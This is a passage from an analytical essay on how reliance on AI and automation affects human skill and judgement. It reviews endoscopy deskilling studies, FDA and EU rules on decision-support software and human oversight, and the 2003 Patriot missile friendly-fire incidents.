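For the experienced group, the interval excludes an effect as large as the Polish 0.69. Both results could still be right, because the studies measured skill at different moments. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit an explanation based on habit. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Because no group went without AI throughout, the trial can't separate the effect of AI from changes over time.

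*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. The unaided detection rate did not decline. It rose among endoscopists who started with high rates and stayed about the same among those who started with low rates. But the endoscopists may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

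According to a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), endoscopists in the Japanese study found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI, the cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed in ways the matching missed. Still, a tester who tracked only the adenoma detection rate could record stable skill while endoscopists got worse at finding larger adenomas and cancers.

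### Controlled experiments outside medicine

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI, but they have mostly lasted minutes and involved people with little expertise. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI helped weak participants to pass. In a second experiment, with 585 participants, the researchers instead selected people by an unaided pretest. The gap was smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the control group 77%. AI users who said they had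 mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, though participants chose how to use the assistant.

People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group had missed some practice and, at least in the first experiment, skipped more of the final problems. Unaided performance can therefore fall as soon as the tool is removed, even when people have lost no established skill, so a tester can't conclude from a single low score that the skill has gone.

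The evidence closest to professional work concerns programmers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that AI access reduced programmers' mastery of an unfamiliar software library in a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin. The experiment had 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time and no later decline appeared, and concludes that the experiments do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. None of the experiments followed experienced professionals through months of routine use.

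### Skill lost and skill never acquired

The programmers were learning a new library, so they had no mastery of it to lose. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the decay of a skill that someone already had. A trainee who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and a test that detects one problem can miss the other. Comparing an expert's scores with her own earlier ones can show whether she has lost skill, but a trainee ought to be improving, so an unchanged score could mean that the AI has held her back.

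It is hard to tell how AI affected the skill of the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the improvement almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03) once the analysis allowed for who did the procedures, because three endoscopists with low rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. No one knows how much the group would have improved in the same two years without AI.

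To find out how training with AI affects unaided skill, researchers have to compare trainees who learn with the tool and trainees who learn without it, then test both groups unaided. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, made such a comparison and found better results in later colonoscopies among trainees who had learned with AI. This runs against the fear, reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, that trainees will depend on AI and that their weaknesses will stay hidden until it is removed. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

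How a tool helps probably matters as much as whether it helps. In a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted AI lowered pupils' later unaided scores, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that later skill depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked for help. A developer could use such results to choose between two interfaces for trainees.

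### What a tester can do before deployment

Skill loss comes from routine use, which doesn't begin until deployment. A reader study occupies each user for a few days at most. Natural cases also provide little information about skill, since most patients have no adenoma. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, researchers need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period, and more if each endoscopist's results resemble one another. The Polish centres, with 19 endoscopists, had fewer than that.

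Testing is easier with archived cases whose answers are known. If every image contains a growth, about 290 readings in each period are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of growths recognised. Fifteen readers could provide these by reading 20 images each per period. This tests whether endoscopists recognise a growth, but not whether they move the camera well enough to bring it into view.

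The most informative substitute is a long pilot with a comparison group. Testers randomly assign half of the users to work with the tool for several months, and test everyone unaided before and after. Suppose the tool group's score falls from 80% to 74%, while the comparison group's rises from 80% to 82% because its members have grown familiar with the test. The tool's estimated effect is then a loss of 8 percentage points, although the tool group's score fell by only 6. A second unaided test a few weeks after the pilot would help to distinguish a habit from a loss of skill, because only a habit should fade quickly. A reassuring result doesn't rule out a loss that takes longer than the pilot to appear. Users who know they will soon lose the tool may also keep practising when permanent users wouldn't.

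If a long pilot is impossible, testers can at least measure unaided performance before deployment, which takes little effort and can't be done properly once people have started using the tool. The baseline should cover several types of case, because users may seek more help with difficult ones. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) warns that heavy users of a tool may later do worse only because they had harder cases, and recommends comparing people on matched cases without AI. Using two test sets of equal difficulty, with half of the users taking each set first, would keep remembered answers from helping users on the second test.

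After deployment, scheduled sessions without the tool can maintain skill and measure it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such sessions, in routine work or in simulation, along with separate audits of performance with and without AI. The dates should be random, as they were for the Polish trial's AI-free days, or clinicians may save their easy cases for these sessions. Announced sessions show how well people perform when they are ready to work alone, but they may perform worse when the software fails halfway through a list. If the tool helps patients, working without it also deprives them of that benefit, a problem that simulation avoids.

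### How airlines and nuclear plants keep skills in use

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews how aviation has handled the same problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand in normal operations and training. Three years later a government inspector found that the agency had no process to ensure pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and was poorly placed to find out how often they practised. An American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule doesn't measure skill, and a pilot can satisfy it while leaving most of each flight to the autopilot.

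Simulator studies of pilots suggest what a better check would include. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the cognitive skills needed for manual flying, which are closer to what a radiologist or an intelligence analyst needs. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach more strongly than total experience did. If medicine is similar, 28 years of experience are a poor guarantee of skill without the tool, and an employer should record how many cases each person has recently handled without it.

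American rules for nuclear reactor operators come closer to testing retained skill. An operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who works less must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. A hospital could similarly test staff regularly on archived scans without assistance and retrain anyone who scores below a set mark.

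That score needs a margin, because retraining takes time. In an example by Gan and Gan, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay above the minimum until then, an organisation has to start about 37% above it. Their model also implies that a better tool can leave an organisation less prepared for a failure, because there is less reason to pay for practice while the tool works. In one illustration, staff with the most accurate tool catch 99.3% of errors while it works and 21.5% when it first fails. With the least accurate tool, they catch 86.8% and 75.0%. An evaluator who tested only the working tools would therefore recommend the one that leaves staff least able to cope without it. These figures come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they don't predict what would happen at a particular hospital.

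## How medical device regulators examine the user

Aviation and nuclear regulators set requirements for operators as well as machines. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, so it can't order an annual test for doctors who use a diagnostic tool. It learns about users mainly from studies that manufacturers run before they sell a product. How much it learns depends on how the law classifies the product and what the manufacturer must submit.

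A hypothetical sepsis tool shows how this works. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. The tool estimates each ward patient's risk from the vital signs and laboratory results in their records, and sends an alert when the risk passes a threshold. A doctor then decides whether to order tests and start antibiotics.

### Is the tool a medical device?

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

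1. **Inputs.** It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. **Information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review.** It is intended to let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

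A stroke tool that reads brain scans fails the inputs criterion and is therefore a device. The sepsis tool is a less obvious case, because the FDA generally doesn't count vital signs that nurses take at separate visits as a pattern, but does count hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. Even if the tool used only occasional measurements, the alert would make it a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient information and raises an alarm. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, so a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output.

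The FDA does not, however, intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends an antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Two companies could therefore build similar models on the same hospital records, and only the one selling the alert would have to submit evidence before sale.

### What changed in January 2026

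The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease was a device. The FDA now uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it chooses not to apply the rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a score for a patient's future risk of heart disease, but a score for the next 24 hours remains subject to review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA doesn't say where the boundary between those two time frames lies.

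The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the recommendations criterion to the independent review criterion. The agency considers the bias stronger in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. The move makes sense, since a doctor with thirty seconds can't review the basis for a recommendation, however well the screen presents it.

The move probably changes little in practice. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that highly automated or time-critical software already failed the recommendations criterion, and failing any one criterion is enough for software to count as a device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has left "time critical" undefined, so developers still have to guess which decisions it covers.

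Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute, although physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. One article is weak support, but the concern is sound, because trials with planted errors have since found that wrong advice misleads physicians. Those trials offer less support for the claim about urgency. The trial in Pakistan, for example, gave every physician the same 75 minutes, so it can't show whether a shorter limit would have made the errors more harmful.

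### Disclosure in place of a test

Suppose the company drops the alert and sells a treatment adviser instead, for patients whose doctors have already diagnosed an infection and have time to think. To meet the independent review criterion, the FDA recommends that the company disclose:

- the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have;
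- a plain-language account of how the company developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the study results;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The FDA adds that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to check that they have met the criterion, but it doesn't say which cases. Because the statute concerns what the software is intended to make possible, a company can qualify without showing that any doctor has reviewed the basis for a recommendation. The company also has no marketing application to submit, so the FDA may never look at the disclosures unless a problem draws its attention.

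The FDA's examples confirm that the criterion is about information. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its users have enough time and training, but the FDA still classes it as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the variables that most influenced the advice. Another program ranks treatments for depression without giving users the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. Both developers could apparently meet the criterion by supplying the missing information, whether or not clinicians then read it.

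A small calculation shows why reading matters. Let $v$ be the share of cases in which a doctor examines the basis for the advice, and $d$ the share of errors that an examination reveals. If the doctor accepts the advice whenever she doesn't examine it, the share of wrong advice that she catches is

$$s = v\,d$$

If a user examines the basis for the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases and spots 80% of the errors in those cases, she catches 24% of all errors. Better disclosure can raise $d$, the share of errors she spots when she looks. But even if $d$ reached 100%, she would catch only 30% of all errors unless disclosure also made her look more often.

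Disclosure could even make her look less carefully. The 46 physicians in the citation experiment described earlier were far more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice when a citation supported that advice. Citations are the kind of basis the FDA wants developers to supply. The physicians may have treated a citation as a reason not to check the source, although the model's answers with and without citations may also have differed in other ways.

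A developer could test for this without a large trial. It would give clinicians a set of cases in which a few recommendations rest on a visible mistake, such as using a kidney test taken before the patient started dialysis. The software would record who opened the explanation, and the clinicians' decisions would show who noticed the mistake. This would measure $v$ and $d$ separately, so the developer would know whether to improve the explanation or find a way to get people to read it.

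### Finding the tasks that could cause harm

The company with the sepsis alert needs the FDA's authorisation, so it has to deal with human factors, the study of how people use equipment and where they go wrong. It starts with a use-related risk analysis, which lists every task a user performs, the errors that could occur and the harm that could follow. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. The company then tries to reduce the risks through design, and tests whether it has succeeded. Part of such an analysis for the sepsis alert might look like this:

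| User's task | Possible error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | A nurse dismisses it along with a dozen others | Treatment starts late |
| Open the right record | A doctor opens another patient's record | The wrong patient gets antibiotics |
| Decide whether the alert is right | A doctor treats a false alert as a diagnosis | The patient's real illness goes untreated |
| Watch patients who have no alert | A doctor takes the silence as reassurance | Nobody recognises sepsis in time |

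Any alarm could cause the errors in the top two rows, while those in the other two are automation bias. A manufacturer that describes the doctor's task as "respond to the alert" will leave out the automation bias errors, and a doctor who follows every alert, right or wrong, will then pass the test. Whether human factors testing examines judgement at all therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer writes the list of tasks.

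The final test is human factors validation, in which representative users perform the critical tasks under realistic conditions. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance*, from the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the FDA updated its main guidance on the subject in 2026 but kept its core expectations, including that manufacturers test participants from each group of users. For the sepsis alert, nurses and doctors would be separate groups. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, sets out a similar process under different names. Manufacturers identify "hazard-related use scenarios" and finish with a "summative evaluation" of the final design.

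The FDA's longstanding advice is to recruit at least 15 people per group. This works well for finding design faults. If a confusing button would mislead one user in five, the chance that it misleads at least one of 15 participants is $1-0.8^{15}$, or about 96%. But 15 people are too few to measure a rate precisely. If each of 15 doctors meets one false alert and nine recognise it, the true share of doctors who would recognise it could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

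Automation bias is also hard to detect with a method built around use errors. When a nurse presses the wrong button, an observer can see the mistake and ask her about it afterwards. But a doctor who accepts a false alert uses the interface correctly. She sees the alert, opens the record and orders the treatment it implies. An observer can identify her mistake only if the test uses cases with known answers, including some in which the alert is wrong.

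### When the FDA asks to see the results

On 29 May 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on how much human factors evidence a company should submit, with effect from 1 August. Agency staff explained it at a July briefing, transcribed in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A company works through up to four decision points:

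- **A.** Is this a change to an authorised device, or a new device that can draw on one of the company's own with a similar interface? If so, go to B. If not, go to C.
- **B.** Does anything change in the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1. If so, go to C.
- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, go to D.
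- **D.** Given the interface's history and complexity, and the existing safeguards, should the FDA see new validation results? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3.

| Category | What the company submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a high-level summary |
| 2 | A reasoned explanation of why it is not submitting new validation results |
| 3 | A full report with the risk analysis and the validation test |

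Under the 2022 draft, any new or affected critical task put a submission in Category 3 (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). The new decision point D lets a company argue that its submission should not be in that category. The FDA's example is a new single-use lancet for drawing blood. Using it involves critical tasks, but its interface is simple and resembles those of existing products, so the FDA doesn't ask for validation results.

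That reasoning suits a lancet better than a sepsis alert. The hard part of using an alert is deciding whether to believe it, and a simple display doesn't make that easier. A company could still argue that its alert has a simple interface, such as a coloured banner with a number, and that similar banners have a long history, but this argument might fail. Anthony Maiorana of the FDA's human factors team said at the briefing that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms are changing what counts as complex, and Lenz lists monitoring among the features that the FDA associates with a complex interface. She also warns companies that reviewers may request results the flowchart doesn't require.

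Another of the FDA's examples is more troubling. A company improves the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, without changing the interface. This goes in Category 1, with a statement that the change doesn't affect human factors. But a better algorithm can change what users do, even if the interface stays the same. Endoscopists who find that the software rarely misses a growth may search less carefully themselves, which is one proposed explanation for the fall in unaided detection at the Polish centres. A company may even be able to make some updates without a new submission, under a plan of the kind covered in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

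The categories determine what a company sends to the FDA, but they don't excuse it from testing. Andrea Fiala, who presented the guidance, stressed that manufacturers must still follow the rules on design and risk management, and that the FDA recommends keeping human factors records whether or not it asks for them. Lenz expects inspectors to look at those records more closely. But hospitals can't read them, and an inspection may come long after doctors have started using the tool.

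### What the draft guidance on AI devices would add

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) deals more directly with how people use advice. Where a person makes the final decision, the FDA suggests asking whether the intended user does at least as well with the new device as alone or with another device. For software that supports decisions about medical images, it says reader studies are typically the main evidence.

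In the draft's Appendix C, on performance, the FDA recommends that companies:

- fix the study protocol and the statistical analysis before starting;
- keep the right answers from those who use the device's output, and the test data from those who develop the model;
- compare the device with a clinician, another device or standard care on the same patients;
- allow for the similarity of repeated measurements from one patient.

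The draft also suggests reporting results separately for subgroups, including users with different skill levels where relevant. Such a breakdown would have shown the gap between inexperienced and very experienced readers in the mammography experiment with planted errors.

The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before analysing them, because the software may be discarding the hard cases. Suppose a tool receives images from 1,000 patients who have a disease, rejects 200 and detects the disease in 760 of the other 800. The company could report a sensitivity of 95%. If the tool would have missed the disease in all 200 rejected images, its sensitivity across all 1,000 patients is 76%. The FDA recommends calculating this worst case. A test of clinicians' judgement should also include the rejected patients, because clinicians may take a missing result as reassurance.

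The FDA comes closest to describing a test of judgement in Appendix D, on usability. It acknowledges that some neural networks are too complex for users to understand fully, so they may be unable to verify the advice independently. It expects users to be more likely to misinterpret model outputs when they have little training in reading them, when a decision is urgent or when updates change the model. For complex devices, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that examines how users interpret the outputs and what they do next. Elsewhere, it cautions that explanations and visual aids can significantly mislead users unless the company has tested them on the intended users.

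This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for decision support. If users of a regulated device can misunderstand an explanation, so can users of an exempt product, whose developer may never have tested its explanation on anyone. The FDA also does not ask, in Appendix C or D of the draft, for cases in which the advice is wrong, or for separate accuracy figures after right and wrong advice. A reader study could satisfy Appendix C with an average improvement that hides a large drop on the cases where the tool failed. The average in the Taplin mammography study hid such a drop. The usability evaluation in Appendix D is also optional for companies whose devices have no critical tasks.

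The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft by early October 2026. It put the final version on the lower-priority half of its guidance agenda for fiscal year 2026. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, who runs the agency's device centre, has said the centre plans to issue the final version. For devices built on generative AI, the FDA has so far asked for comments on a discussion paper, which Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes as neither draft nor final guidance.

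### What evidence authorised devices have

Companies bring most AI devices to the American market through the 510(k) route, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Many publish little clinical evidence. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined public records for 903 devices. They found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 devices (56%) and statements that the company had done none for 218 (24%). Only 12 devices had a randomised study.

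The share of devices with published evidence about clinicians' decisions must be smaller than the 56%, because a company can run a clinical performance study without involving a clinician. It can feed patients' scans to the software and compare the output with a confirmed diagnosis. However, a company may have sent the FDA human factors results that don't appear in the public summary.

The FDA's 2025 draft includes a model summary for an invented program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The summary tells users to combine the result with their own judgement, but the performance figures in its comparison with an older product are all for the software: a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 56%, so 44% of positive results are false. These figures imply that about one patient in five in the test had the disease. In a clinic where one in fifty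 has it, only about 9% of positive results would be right, and the figures don't show whether doctors would adjust for that.

### Human oversight in the European Union

European law names the problem outright. Under Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

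- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The list covers more of cognitive autonomy than the FDA's independent review criterion, because it includes the power to disagree. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that made junior doctors justify every decision to override the system, but never a decision to agree with it, would have trouble showing that those doctors had real authority.

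Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, however, because people can doubt advice and still follow it, as many clinicians evidently did in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. A provider might claim compliance by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Article 9 requires testing before sale, against metrics the provider has defined in advance, but it doesn't require testers to watch people use the system or to include wrong outputs.

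A sepsis alert would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Medical devices fall into that class when device law requires an independent body to assess them, and current EU device rules require this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of the act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. If legislators adopt this change, Article 14 may affect the sepsis alert only through later device rules.

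Under the act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. IEC 62366-1 already gives manufacturers a procedure for testing users, but it sets no minimum share of wrong advice that users must catch. Unless a standard provides a figure or a method for choosing one, each provider will have to decide what effective oversight means and persuade an assessor to agree.

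### Lighter rules or stricter tests?

Supporters of lighter regulation appeal to the Cures Act, in which Congress left room for medical software outside the FDA's control. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the agency's 2022 guidance departed unacceptably from the Act. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations also criticised the draft guidance for AI devices, which they found at least partly redundant with existing guidance.

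The 2022 rules also had faults. Gonzalez and Newberger describe the rules' disclosure requirements as almost impossible to meet, and a doctor is unlikely to read pages of technical detail between patients. The FDA now asks developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overload. It had earlier insisted on a list of options instead of a single recommendation, but there was little evidence that this protected judgement. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the ranked list seemed the most dangerous format, which gives no reason to think that a list makes people more careful.

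The critics include Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise the industry. They agree that the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also note that the agency changed its policy without asking for public comment, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of safety.

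The critics have the stronger argument about evidence, but that doesn't mean the FDA should review every program that matches patients to a guideline. Full review would delay useful tools, and manufacturers' current human factors validation might not detect automation bias anyway. Regulators could address the gap with less burden by requiring developers who claim the exemption to keep on file the results of a short test, showing how often typical users examined the basis for the advice and how often they caught a visible error. Until regulators require something like this, nobody may test whether a hospital's doctors check an exempt tool's advice unless the hospital chooses to do so after buying it.

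## The Patriot shootdowns and the Pentagon's guidance on testing operators

The US Department of Defense trains and commands the people who use its equipment, so it can test people and equipment together and change either. The FDA has no such power over doctors. Even so, US Army Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew, after the system's software reported missiles that did not exist.

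Patriot is only partly a decision-support tool. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies targets and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

### A missile symbol and one minute to decide

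In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer matched the aircraft's flight profile to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and the icon on this crew's screen showed a missile heading straight for them. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

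The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat in Iraq. In principle, the crew had four ways to find out that the icon was wrong. Two relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically.

| Possible check | Why it failed |
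|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF signal | The Tornado didn't reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display |
| Unencrypted IFF signal, used by all coalition aircraft | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery |
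| Waiting | The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the crew's training was to fire early |

Waiting was the only option entirely within the crew's control, and it meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong. They complied with the rules for self-defence. Given what they knew, a careful crew might have fired too, so the decision alone is weak evidence of automation bias. The crew needed a reason to doubt the icon, but according to the Ministry of Defence, the Army had trained them to trust the system and recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

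They had good reason for doubt because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reports that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose a tester measured only the software's accuracy on aircraft and found that it was 99.99%, meaning that the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over the campaign, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong.

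Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time for a second look. The second shootdown began on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own radar, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 nearby. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

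Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, the director had not decided to accept the computer's advice to fire. He either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what returning the launchers to ready would do. A two-stage test would have missed this error because he never knowingly decided to fire. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias.

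### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units could not reliably share what their sensors saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

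Hawley's team from the Army Research Laboratory investigated how crews had come to trust the system so much. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley traces the problem to designers who automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. He finds that developers paid little attention during design and testing to what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 then encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. The Army emphasised rote drills in training and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

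Crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to question the computer. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in keeping track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied. They lost these skills at least partly because the Army stopped asking them to practise, whereas endoscopists may lose skill because software does part of their work.

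The Army had been warned before the shootdowns. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted everything that happened. More importantly for testers, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. According to Hawley, developers did not fully address these errors in software upgrades, and information about them never reached operator training.

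No affordable flight test could have measured the danger directly. If a friendly aircraft is shot down once in about 20,000 sorties, as happened in Iraq, testers need about 61,000 sorties for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shootdown. So they have to create the false tracks themselves, much as medical researchers plant wrong diagnoses. The Defense Science Board's full report, as Hawley quotes it, recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Tests need such surprises too, because crews who know what is coming can prepare the right response.

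*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes changes the Army made. A new "Weapon Safe" setting required operators to explicitly consent to an engagement, and trainees learned to question the computer's classifications. Yet after a later operational test, the Pentagon's testing director, J. Michael Gilmore, reported that operating Patriot took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not go as planned. Evidently, adding a consent button does not give operators the knowledge to use it well. Hawley argues that for years the Army had claimed "positive human control" over Patriot when this meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

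Requiring people to check everything would also lead to deaths, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. In Iraq, the Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because approval could take longer than a missile's flight. By luck, no more missiles came. A test with false tracks but no real missiles would have made this restriction look like a complete success.

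### Who tests military equipment, and which programmes escape

Military testing has two main parts. Developmental testing helps engineers design a system and verify that it meets its technical specifications. Operational testing examines how the finished system performs with its intended users in realistic missions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's basic division as safety of flight versus tactics. A developmental test of Patriot could establish how often the software misclassifies aircraft, while an operational test could establish whether crews notice the errors.

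Hawley objects that evidence from formal tests with crews usually comes too late. By the time crews test a nearly complete system, the programme has little time or money left to redesign it, so managers tend to accept the design and ask the crews to compensate through training. Testers can avoid this by giving users a prototype early, while the programme can still change which decisions the machine makes.

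The military services run their own operational tests, but an independent office oversees the most important ones. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the officials who buy weapons would not be the only judges of whether the weapons work. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational testing. The director also reports to Congress.

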